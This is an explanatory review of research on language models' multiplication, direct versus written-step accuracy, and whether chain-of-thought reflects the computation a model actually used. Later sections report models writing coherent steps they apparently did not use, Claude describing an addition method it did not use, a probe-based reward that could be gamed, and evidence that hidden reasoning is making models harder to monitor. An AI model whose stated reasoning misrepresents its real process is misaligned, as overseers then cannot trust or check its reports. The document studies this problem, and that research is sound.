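A reply in the wrong format can make a model look much worse than it is. Qwen3.5-397B, an open model, got 90.6% of the four-digit problems right when given ten solved examples and 0% when given none. The zero probably reflects the format of its replies, since the model can evidently multiply. When the researchers used OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to other companies' servers, instead of running the model themselves, it scored 99.3%. A difference of a few points between two models may therefore come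 from how they were run.

Models also split numbers into tokens differently. Qwen models use one token per digit, while Llama 3 groups up to three digits into one token. If the grouping starts from the left, the token "482" stands for 4,820 in 4821 but for 48,200 in 48217, so the model has to infer the token's place value from the length of the number. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) put spaces between the digits so that a Llama model would process each digit as a separate token.

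The wording of the question affects accuracy. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) measured the largest n for which a model correctly multiplies every pair of numbers up to n. For Qwen2.5-14B, n was 26 with one prompt and 43 with another, although both asked for only the number. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) found that extra tokens without content, such as a count from 1 to 100 before the answer, also sometimes raise accuracy.

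### GPT-3 and GPT-4

In 2020, GPT-3 got 29.2% of products right when both factors were below 100, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). In 2023, Shen and colleagues simply asked GPT-4 "What is a × b?", without forbidding written steps. These are its scores, averaged over the two orders of the factors:

| Digits in one factor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 98% |
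| 2 | | 98% | 95% | 78% | 59% |
| 3 | | | 59% | 26% | 15% |
| 4 | | | | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | | | | | 0% |

These scores differ somewhat from Qiu and colleagues' figures, given at the start, perhaps because the prompts or versions of GPT-4 were different. Chance could also account for several points of the difference, since Qiu and colleagues used 100 problems per size.

The following year, Deng and colleagues compared the two ways of answering. They showed GPT-4 five solved examples, either with the written steps or with only the answers:

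| Problem size | Direct answer | Written steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 4% | 77% |
| 5 × 5 | 0% | 44% |
| 7 × 7 | 0% | 3% |
| 9 × 9 | 0% | 0% |

Writing out the steps made GPT-4 much more accurate at 4 × 4 multiplication, but its accuracy fell faster on larger problems than the added steps alone would explain. If it wrote the same steps as GPT-2 Small and its errors were independent, it got about 0.6% of the step tokens wrong at 4 × 4, 1.1% at 5 × 5 and 2.3% at 7 × 7. Either each step must have been harder for GPT-4 in longer problems, or it must have lost track of its place more often. GPT-2 Small, a far smaller model, got 100% at all four sizes after training on the steps, so GPT-4's problem was too little practice with the procedure rather than too little capacity.

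### Four-digit products in 2026

The table shows the direct scores from *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, without any extra tokens. The second task is nested arithmetic, which the researchers took from Greenblatt. Each problem has five to seven operations on numbers from −99 to 99, including whole-number division and remainders. A shorter example is ((1 + 3) − (15 mod 7)) × 2 = 6.

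| Model | 4 × 4 multiplication | Nested arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.3% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% | 51.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.0% | 23.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.0% | 13.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.6% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.6% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 31.5% |
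| GLM-5 | 42.2% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 23.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31.5% | 12.4% |

The researchers warn against reading these scores as a ranking, because they could not control how each company ran its model. Judging by the published margins of error, nearly all 1,000 replies were kept for GPT-5.2 on both tasks and for Claude Opus 4.6 on multiplication, so discarded replies probably had little effect on those scores. Only about 400 were kept for Opus 4.6 on nested arithmetic, so its 61.7% on that task is probably too high.

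The models rank quite differently on the two tasks. Qwen3.5 comes first in multiplication but ninth in nested arithmetic, and Kimi K2.5 falls from fourth to seventh. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation is about 0.4, where 1 would mean the same order on both tasks and 0 would mean no relation. A model's multiplication score is therefore a poor guide even to its performance on other arithmetic without written steps.

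One likely reason is that a network can compute digit products in parallel but has to work out nested brackets in order. Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 may also have been trained on much more long multiplication than nested expressions, but these scores aren't enough to confirm that.

GPT-5.5 is the only model that does almost perfectly on both four-digit multiplication and nested arithmetic. It scored 99.8% on nested arithmetic, where Greenblatt had earlier measured 10.5% for GPT-4, 15.0% for GPT-4o and 25.0% for GPT-5.2. Hidden reasoning could explain the jump, and nobody outside OpenAI can fully rule it out. Calculator use is less likely, since a calculator would be unlikely to get 1.5% of the four-digit products wrong.

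### Smaller and larger numbers

A model that does badly on four-digit numbers can still multiply small ones correctly. Sato tested GPT-5.2 on every product of two numbers up to 126, almost 16,000 problems, and it made no mistakes. Its first error was on 127 × 82, where it answered 10,314 instead of 10,414.

Larger models seem to rely less on having seen a particular problem, although a large model could have memorised all the products in this range. Sato compared accuracy with how often the relevant terms appear in C4, a large collection of web text, and found some evidence of memorisation in small models. The correlation was 0.27 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) and 0.04 for the largest (72 billion). Memorisation is an even less plausible explanation for GPT-5.5's score at 4 × 4, where there are 81 million possible problems.

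A model with high average accuracy can still get easy problems wrong. Qwen2.5-72B got 98.6% of the products up to 99 × 99 right, but made its first error when one of the factors was 43. One such error can make the result of a longer calculation wrong.

There is less evidence on direct answers beyond four digits. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* used four-digit factors because most models got more than 90% of three-digit problems right, while five-digit problems were too hard for them. Kreitner and colleagues used numbers with up to 15 significant digits, including decimals. In their tests, models with little or no reasoning did very well on addition but poorly on multiplication, where no model without reasoning scored above 60% on a measure of how much of the number is right before the first wrong digit.

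### First and last digits

Some older models found the first digit of a product easier than the last, although the last depends on only two input digits. Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, tested two sizes of Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, all open models from 2023. They ran each problem many times with random parts of the network switched off and measured how much probability the model gave the correct digit. These are the averages for 5 × 5 problems:

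| Model | First digit | Last digit | Last digit, after the correct earlier digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.55 |

These figures are probabilities, not accuracies, each averaged over only ten problems. Gambardella and colleagues suggest that the models find the first digit by rounding the factors. For example, rounding 592 × 392 to 600 × 400 gives 240,000, which has the same first digit as the correct product, 232,064.

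The last column is harder to explain, because the last digit doesn't depend on the earlier ones. Gambardella and colleagues suggest that a model's internal state differs after a wrong digit, which makes further wrong digits more likely. Part of the effect may have a simpler explanation. In the example above, both Llama models most often ended the answer where the sixth digit should have been. They may have correctly computed that the product ends in 4 but not how long the answer should be, and the correct earlier digits would have helped with the length.

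Bolton and colleagues gave five small models from 2026 almost 17,000 problems, from 1 × 1 to 3 × 4 digits, and let them write at most ten tokens. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% of the answers right, but only 26.5% at 3 × 3. Its answers were off by 1.1% on average, so they were usually about the right size.

When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one 92.7% of the time. Random wrong digits would match about 44% of the time. An answer with the correct units digit and the correct parity in the tens digit has the correct remainder after division by 20. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks parity more reliably than the exact digit, which would fit the repeating number patterns that other researchers have found inside language models, but they did not examine the model's internal states. The tendency to preserve parity was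 weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 4.

Errors in digits further left looked more like wrong carries. In the ten-thousands place, 64% of the wrong digits were off by one, and in the hundred-thousands place, 85% were. Problems without carries, such as 40 × 22, were also easier than problems with many, such as 99 × 55.

### The same problem as digits, words, images and sound

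A model might fail on a multiplication problem because it misreads the numbers. To separate reading from calculating, Balter and colleagues presented the same 10,000 problems as digits, number words, images and, for some models, speech. When they asked the models only to identify the numbers, more than 99% of replies were right for each form, so most of the errors must have come from calculation.

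They predicted these errors from the measure of difficulty mentioned at the start, total digits times nonzero digits, which they call the arithmetic load C. For each model and form, they fitted the curve

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁·C))

where β₀ sets the accuracy on easy problems and β₁, which is negative, sets how quickly it falls. The load at which the curve reaches 50% is then −β₀/β₁:

| Model | Digits | Words | Image of digits | Image of words | Speech |
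|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74 | 74 | 75 | 74 | – |
| Grok 4.20 | 70 | 65 | 62 | 51 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 69 | 68 | 67 | 61 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 | 53 | 53 | 53 | 54 |
| GPT-4o | 53 | 53 | 52 | 52 | 53 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 51 | 50 | 50 | 50 | – |

The form of the problem made hardly any difference for most models. Words and digits produce very different tokens, so these models probably turn both into a similar internal form, unless they first rewrote the words as digits in their reply. Grok 4.20 did much worse with images of words, and GPT-5.4 did somewhat worse. The speech figure for GPT-4o comes from a separate audio version of the model.

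With no zeros in the factors, the load is 36 at 3 × 3, 64 at 4 × 4 and 100 at 5 × 5. The fitted curves for problems written in digits then give these accuracies:

| Model | 3 × 3 | 4 × 4 | 5 × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 68% | under 1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 98% | 67% | 3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 97% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 18% | under 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 21% | under 1% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 86% | 19% | under 1% |

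The load explains between 35% and 69% of the variation in whether answers are right, and in most cases more than half. Balter and colleagues also tried measures that count carries, but these predicted the errors only slightly better. The load is useful because it is quick to calculate.

The load measure's main weakness is that it ignores how the digits are divided between the factors. Without zeros, problems of sizes 1 × 5, 2 × 4 and 3 × 3 all have a load of 36, but in the 2023 test by Shen and colleagues, GPT-4 got 98%, 78% and 59% of them right. The total number of digit products rises only from 8 to 9 between the last two sizes. The number in the fullest column changes more, from one at 1 × 5 to two at 2 × 4 and three at 3 × 3. A measure based on this column might predict errors better, which would fit the fact that networks trained from scratch struggle with the middle digits.

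### Which procedure the models favour

Balter and colleagues also tested whether the two Qwen3-VL models favour multiplying in columns, splitting a factor, or rounding. They added the opening of a solution to the problem, such as "Decomposition: split one factor into place-value parts", and measured the probability the model assigned to these words, without having it solve the problem. They compared this with the probability of a neutral opening that only announced a step-by-step solution.

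Of the three openings, splitting a factor was the most probable for both models, with both text and images, though its lead was very small for the smaller model with text. The larger model assigned all three openings a lower probability than the neutral one, so its ranking of the three may partly reflect their wording.

The models did not seem to match the procedure to the problem. Balter and colleagues designed the problems in three roughly equal groups, one for each procedure. Splitting, for example, suits 47 × 60. The most probable opening matched the intended procedure in only 29% to 34% of cases, about as often as if a model had used the same procedure every time.

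In another experiment, they trained the models further on solutions that used only one of the procedures. When this changed whether an answer was correct, the change was almost always for the worse. Across 432 comparisons for each model, the smaller model gained 1 correct answer and lost 113, and the larger gained 4 and lost 117. About half of the previously correct answers became wrong.

Balter and colleagues conclude that the models do better when they choose a procedure themselves than when they use any fixed one. But they also trained a control version on solutions in the same general style with no particular procedure, and that training also did much more harm than good. The damage may therefore come from training on about a thousand artificial solutions, whatever procedure they contain.

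### When models can write as much as they need

Current models can still solve far harder multiplication problems when they write out the steps than when they answer directly. In the study by Balter and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors up to a load of 100. It used at least ten times as many output tokens as the other models and took over an hour for each form of the problems, while the others took minutes. In further tests, its accuracy began to fall only at a load of about 360, which corresponds to multiplying two ten-digit numbers with one zero in each.

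An informal test, *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), is consistent with this. It gave 67 models seven problems, five times each, without restricting how they answered. In the June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right, including 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. No model had solved that problem in May 2025, but the answer key was wrong then because the program had rounded the product.

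Kreitner and colleagues report that models used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for a single difficult calculation, such as a long multiplication or division. Multiplying two 15-digit numbers in the row-by-row format of Deng and colleagues would take about 700 tokens. The models' reasoning was therefore much longer than the multiplication requires, probably because they explained, repeated or checked many of the steps.

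## Whether the written steps are the steps the model used

When a model writes far more than a multiplication needs, some of the text may play no part in producing the answer. This can also happen with short solutions. Any large model can answer 12 × 3 immediately, so if it writes 10 × 3 = 30, 2 × 3 = 6 and 30 + 6 = 36, it may not have used those steps to get 36, though a reader will probably assume it did.

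GPT-4 solved 5 × 5 problems only when it wrote out steps, so the written tokens must have helped, but the model may not have used them in the way the text suggests. Greenblatt found that even tokens without content sometimes raise accuracy, so a model could use the extra forward passes for a calculation that has little to do with the text. A model may also use only part of what it has written, like the addition network of Lee and colleagues, which used the earlier digits only to work out the carry. The wording or spacing of the steps could also, in principle, contain information that a reader would overlook.

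### Four tests on one problem

Multiplication makes it easier to test whether the written steps are the ones the model used, because the experimenter knows the correct value of every step. For 62 × 79, the partial products are 62 × 9 = 558 and 62 × 70 = 4340, which add up to 4898.

The simplest test, comparing each written number with the correct one, finds mistakes but cannot show whether the model used those numbers to reach its answer. A model can write two correct partial products and then recall the final product instead of adding them.

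To test for use, the experimenter can stop the model after it has written both rows, change 558 to 563 and let it continue. The sum it writes next has several possible explanations:

| Sum | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 4903 | The model added the rows as they now stand, 563 + 4340 |
| 4898 | It recalled the product, recalculated it from the factors, or noticed the wrong row and corrected for it |
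| Any other number | It tried to add the altered rows and made a slip, or the change disturbed some other method |

An answer of 4903 indicates that the model used the row, but 4898 is ambiguous because the model could have either ignored the row or read it and corrected the error.

Another test is to stop the model after it writes 558 and make it answer immediately. If it still writes 4898, it did not need to write the second row. It might still use that row when it does write it, which the experimenter can test by altering the row.

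Finally, a researcher can use a probe to look for the answer in the model's hidden state before the model writes any steps. The probe should predict a middle digit, because a model can find the outer digits without having the whole product. If the probe can read the 9 in the tens place, the model has probably already calculated or recalled most of the answer. The model could still get its final answer by adding the rows instead of using that early result, so this test works best alongside an alteration.

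### The 2023 experiments

The tests of cutting and altering steps come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave a language model with 175 billion parameters eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 written solutions to each question, usually three to six sentences long. In one test, they cut the solution off after each sentence in turn and asked the model for its answer. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the first model continued the solution from there.

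They turned the results of each test into a score, which is roughly the average share of answers that changed over all the places where they cut or altered the text. A score of 0 means that the answer never changed. These are four of the eight sets:

| Questions | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps | Score, cutting | Score, mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
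| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On easy science questions, the model almost always gave the same answer whatever happened to the steps, much as one would expect for 12 × 3. On logic questions, the steps hardly improved accuracy, yet the answers depended on them more than in any other set except algebra. Comparing accuracy with and without steps can therefore miss steps that a model uses, because they may lead it to wrong answers as often as to right ones.

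Lanham and colleagues also tested two of the alternative explanations. Replacing the steps with rows of dots did not raise accuracy, so extra passes alone did not explain this model's gains. Having another model reword the steps made almost no difference, so information hidden in the phrasing is also an unlikely explanation.

They then used addition to control the difficulty, with sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 two- or three-digit numbers. Larger models gave the same answer with and without steps more often than smaller ones, and every model did so more often on easier sums. This fits the idea that a model relies less on steps when it can do without them. But the addition experiment only compared final answers. A model that gets 264 + 964 = 1228 with and without steps may have added directly in one case and followed its steps in the other. To find out, they would have had to change a step. Lanham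 and colleagues note that they had no independent way to determine how the model had reasoned.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

Two years later, Anthropic researchers compared a model's internal calculation with the model's own description of it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The researchers built an approximate copy of the model, replacing the neurons in its feed-forward layers with 30 million "features", many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They traced which features influenced which others on a given prompt, then suppressed groups of features in the original model to check whether its output changed as they had predicted from the copy.

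Researchers found that the model computes 36 + 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the sum at about 92. The other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it instead described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

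Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a less technical account of the study, suggests that the mismatch arises because a model learns to explain arithmetic from explanations people have written but has to develop its own way of doing sums internally.

This is good evidence that a model's description of its method can be wrong. It is weaker evidence about steps written before the answer, because Claude gave its explanation afterward, when it could no longer affect the result. If the model had written 6 + 9 = 15 first, later passes could have used the 15. The sum is also easy enough to answer without written steps. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they try, so it cannot yet serve as a routine check on written steps.

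### Scoring the match between text and calculation

In *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (September 2026), Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues applied the alteration test to multiplication itself. They gave three open models about 3,000 problems with two-digit factors. The prompt required long multiplication, so the models had to write both partial products, then the sum, then the final answer.

For each training problem, they raised or lowered one row at a time by 1 to 9. If the model's new sum was exactly right for the altered rows in at least one of two trials, they counted the model as using the rows. Otherwise they counted it as recalling the product. They then trained a probe to predict this label from the hidden state just before the model writes the sum, which let them classify new answers without altering anything. Across the study's three kinds of task, the probes were right on 83% to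 91% of new examples.

The check on the text was simpler. Hong and colleagues counted the written steps as coherent if the two rows added up to the final answer, whether or not that answer was correct. This gives four combinations, shown here in percent of all answers:

| Model | Rows used, coherent | Rows used, not coherent | Rows not used, coherent | Rows not used, not coherent | Correct answers |
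|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.2 | 26.2 | 7.9 | 53.7 | 34.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 54.4 | 6.0 | 15.8 | 23.8 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.4 | 7.9 | 23.6 | 10.2 | 76.3 |

Let a, b, c and d be the four shares from left to right. The text and the probe agree in a and d and disagree in b and c. The agreement score is

½ · [2a / (2a + b + c) + 2d / (2d + b + c)]

which is 1 for perfect agreement. Llama scored 0.587, Qwen3-8B 0.590 and Gemma 0.759. Both halves of the formula count equally even if one kind of agreement is rare, which is why Qwen3-8B scores only 0.590 although the text and the probe agree on 68.6% of its answers.

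The third column contains the cases that would mislead a reader. In almost a quarter of Qwen3-8B's answers, the rows added up, but the model apparently did not get its answer by adding them.

The second column is harder to interpret. It includes Qwen3-8B's answer to 62 × 79, in which the model wrote the correct partial products, 558 and 4340, but gave their sum as 4858 instead of 4898. According to the probe, the model had used both partial products. Hong and colleagues count this as a mismatch because the written numbers do not add up. Yet a reader would conclude from the solution, as the probe suggests, that the model added 558 and 4340 and got one digit wrong. The score therefore counts an addition error as a misleading description of the calculation, and such errors make up most of Llama's disagreements.

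A more direct measure is how often the models used the rows they had written. The first two columns add up to 38.4% for Llama, 60.4% for Gemma and 66.3% for Qwen3-8B. These figures are probably too low because only exact sums were counted, so a model that adds 563 and 4340 but writes 4893 is labelled as recalling the product. Llama made so many mistakes that failed additions may make up a large part of its last column.

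Some of Llama's answers, though, did not come from adding the rows it wrote. Its rows added up to its final answer in only 20.1% of cases, but 34.7% of its answers were correct. So in at least 14.6% of cases, it gave the right product after writing rows that do not add up to it. Unless the checking program misread the layout, at least one row in each of these cases must have been wrong.

### Does the probe detect what it should?

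The probe seems to detect use of the rows, not just whether the model is going to be right. Hong and colleagues tested this by comparing wrong answers in which the model had followed its rows with correct answers in which it had not. A probe for correctness would give the correct answers higher scores. For Qwen3-8B, the wrong answers scored higher, with an average of 0.585 against 0.340. The difference was smaller for Gemma, at 0.595 against 0.496.

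Another method, which needs no probe, measures the model's attention to the two rows while it writes the sum. It agreed with the alteration test on 73% of answers for Llama, 78% for Gemma and 65% for Qwen3-8B. Labelling every Qwen3-8B answer as using the rows would agree about 66% of the time, so the attention measure adds little support to the results for that model.

Qwen3-14B relied on its written steps less than the smaller Qwen3-8B. It got 80.5% of the problems right, slightly more than Qwen3-8B, but its sum followed the altered row in only 45.6% of cases. In 40.3% of cases it wrote coherent rows but apparently did not use them. Lanham and colleagues had found the same tendency on addition problems, although Hong and colleagues caution that one larger model on one task does not establish a trend.

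### Training models to use their steps

Hong and colleagues then trained the models to bring the text and the calculation closer together. The reward for an answer y was

r(y) = accuracy + λ · match

where "match" is 1 if the text and the probe agree and 0 otherwise, and λ was set to 1. They compared three ways of training. Rejection sampling generates 16 answers to each problem and trains the model on those in which the text and the probe agree, whether or not they are correct. Preference training (DPO) teaches the model to favour answers with a high reward over answers with a low one. The third method, a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, had smaller effects and lowered Llama's agreement score to 0.521. The table gives the method with the highest agreement score for each model:

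| Model | Method | Agreement score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rejection sampling | 0.587 → 0.692 | 34.7% → 46.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Preference training | 0.590 → 0.678 | 76.3% → 84.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Preference training | 0.759 → 0.870 | 62.9% → 78.8% |

A model could earn this reward by changing its hidden states to satisfy the probe while calculating as before. To check for this, Hong and colleagues altered partial products again. Among the problems that had moved towards agreement, the alteration changed the output in 29% of cases before training and 72% afterwards. The increase over all test problems was smaller. The models had thus begun to add the rows they wrote, at least on some problems. This also explains why preference training raised accuracy on multiplication even when the reward depended only on the match.

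On other tasks, the same kind of training changed the written steps instead. One task asked two-step factual questions, such as "Who is the mother of Hailey Bieber's spouse?" Before training, the models often named the right intermediate person in their steps when the probe found no sign that they had recalled that person internally. After training, they did this less often, but how they reached the answer had hardly changed. Training on multiplication improved agreement on the other tasks by at most 0.03.

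Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a reward that needs no probe and depends on how much the written reasoning reveals about the model's own output. They report that the reasoning became more relevant to the final answer. For multiplication, such a reward would have a weakness, since the line 48 + 360 = 408 reveals the answer completely even if the model already had the answer before writing it. Showing that the model had used the 48 would still require an alteration test.

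### Harder problems without visible steps

Models can also take intermediate steps that they never write down. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They found that features for Texas were active inside the model before it answered. When they suppressed these and activated the features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had worked out the state first, though a more direct association between Dallas and Austin also contributed to its original answer.

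By late 2026, models could do much longer reasoning without writing out the steps. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models before release, measured the difficulty of mathematics problems by estimating how long a strong competition student would need. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*. The models tested before it could solve only problems that would take the student up to about 6 minutes this way. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in the institute's accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

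These results add to the problems that a model can solve without written steps, as it can 12 × 3. When a model can do this, solving the same problem with steps doesn't show that the steps helped. The model may still use the steps when it writes them, so its ability to do without them is only indirect evidence of whether it used them. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) likewise call this ability an imperfect proxy for how much a reader can learn from written reasoning, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*

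Wang and colleagues traced the ability partly to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Models with lower perplexity, which predict text better, could do more without written steps. draganover (2026) collected further evidence in the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and also found a strong correlation. If the relationship holds, the ability will grow as developers improve their models in the usual way, even if nobody trains for it.

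Wang and colleagues also found that changes to the network's design can have the same effect. draganover mentions press reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it writes a token, so it depends less on writing down intermediate results.

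## What the task can and cannot show about reasoning in general

According to *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, researchers have studied multiplication mainly to find the limits of transformers, not to understand multiplication. But how difficult long products are for a network depends on its design, its training and how the problem is written, as well as on the task. Applying such a result to another reasoning task requires showing that the two tasks are similar in the relevant way.

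### How multiplication differs from most reasoning

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes planning, which means deciding on the steps and their order, from execution, which means carrying them out. For example, an assistant choosing a flight might plan to check the times, baggage rules and reviews, then apply discounts, and then compare prices. Long multiplication requires only execution, because someone who multiplies 4821 by 7396 already knows the steps. A model's success or failure at it therefore doesn't show whether the model can plan. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), a set of 820 problems, is a better test of planning. One problem is a version of the wolf, goat and cabbage river-crossing puzzle, with weight limits that rule out the textbook solution.

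The steps also follow the same pattern in every multiplication, and a network can do many of them in parallel. This limits what the task can show about internalised steps. GPT-2 Small learned to multiply nine-digit numbers without writing out the steps, but with the same training method it was still much less accurate on word problems without written steps than with them. Each word problem needs its own steps.

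Each step in a multiplication is either right or wrong, and one wrong digit usually makes the answer wrong. A legal argument may still hold when one of its points is weak, so formulas for how errors add up in arithmetic do not directly predict how often such an argument fails. Readers also cannot always check the steps of a legal argument as reliably as the lines of a multiplication.

Multiplication requires no knowledge of the world and almost no interpretation of language. In another problem from Patel and colleagues, a historian asks which building hosted a meeting described in a letter from October 1955. The letterhead contains a ZIP code, but the US introduced ZIP codes only in 1963, so the letter is probably not genuine. A model that multiplies perfectly could still miss this. We also can't conclude from results on multiplication that written steps help as much when the difficulty is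 remembering a fact or noticing a false assumption.

### The inference drawn in 2023

Dziri and colleagues made the best-known argument from multiplication to reasoning in general. In a summary for the research institute Ai2, they wrote that generating text one token after another, as transformers do, "poses an inherent challenge" that written steps cannot resolve. When they showed GPT-4 examples with written steps, its accuracy on 3-digit by 3-digit problems rose from 59% to 92%, but it stayed near zero on the most complex problems. Training GPT-3 on multiplication did not help it solve problems larger than those in the training data.

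Elsewhere in its summary, "Faith and Fate" says more cautiously that transformers "may have fundamental weaknesses" in certain tasks with many dependent steps. It does not claim that transformers can't learn multiplication at all, since GPT-3 was almost perfect within its training range. It also suggests remedies, such as adding a planning module or letting a model revise its answers.

The stronger claim has not held up. GPT-4 got 4% of four-digit products right in 2023. The best models of 2026 get 98% to 99% right without writing any steps, and they still produce one token at a time. With written steps, Gemini 3.1 Pro began to make mistakes only when both factors had about ten digits. Revising answers did help, but it did not require a separate module. Reinforcement learning taught Qwen2.5-7B to reject many of its own wrong attempts and try again.

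Accuracy still falls as problems grow, but better training has moved the point at which models fail from three or four digits to about ten, so the failures of 2023 were not evidence of a fixed limit. Dziri and colleagues showed what particular models could do after particular kinds of training, which was not enough to support a conclusion about all transformers.

### Why weak mental arithmetic is compatible with strong reasoning

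Claude Opus 4.6 got only about two thirds of four-digit products right when it had to answer directly. Yet in November 2026 a mathematician working with Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

These results are compatible because a model that writes out its reasoning uses far more forward passes than one that answers directly. Mathematicians who can't multiply four-digit numbers in their heads can still prove theorems on paper. Most proofs don't require multiplying such large numbers, and when one does, a model can write out the calculation.

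Sinha and colleagues tested models on a much simpler task. They gave models a list of words, each with a number from −99 to 99, and asked them to look up a series of words and keep a running total of their numbers. The models didn't have to find a plan or know any facts. Without written steps, DeepSeek-V3 could not do even four additions in one reply. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100, and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

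Small improvements in reliability can also make much longer reasoning possible. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects an error, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is about

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If errors at each step are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per step has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error, while a model with 99.9% accuracy has the same chance of completing 693. A test with only a few steps would hardly distinguish the two models.

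The formula assumes a constant error rate, but Sinha and colleagues found that the error rate rose during the task. To find out why, they changed the earlier answers in the conversation. Models, including larger ones, made more mistakes when those answers contained errors. Models trained to reason at length were not affected, which is another reason that results from models that answer directly are a poor guide to long written reasoning.

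### Puzzles whose answers grow with their size

The 2025 dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues) raised many of the same questions. In that paper, researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, several actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there.

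On small puzzles, models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well or better without long reasoning. Long reasoning helped on medium puzzles, but on large ones accuracy fell to zero either way. As the puzzles approached that size, the models wrote less, although they had room to write more. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve planning problems.

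In the Tower of Hanoi, however, each additional disk roughly doubles the length of the answer, while the rule for choosing the next move remains simple. A solution for n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimated about ten tokens per move, which gives these lengths:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
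| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

The models could write at most 64,000 tokens, so none could list the moves for the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution, and their programs were usually right, though the test was small. Writing a program for such a well-known puzzle shows that a model can produce the method, but not that it can carry it out. Lawsen also pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues had counted the models' answers to these impossible puzzles as failures.

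In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. Most of their argument still held, because the models had already failed on smaller puzzles. Lawsen acknowledges that the failures began well below the token limit and suggests that the models cut their answers short. One model's output included "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". But cutting an answer short doesn't explain wrong moves early in the solution, and with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255.

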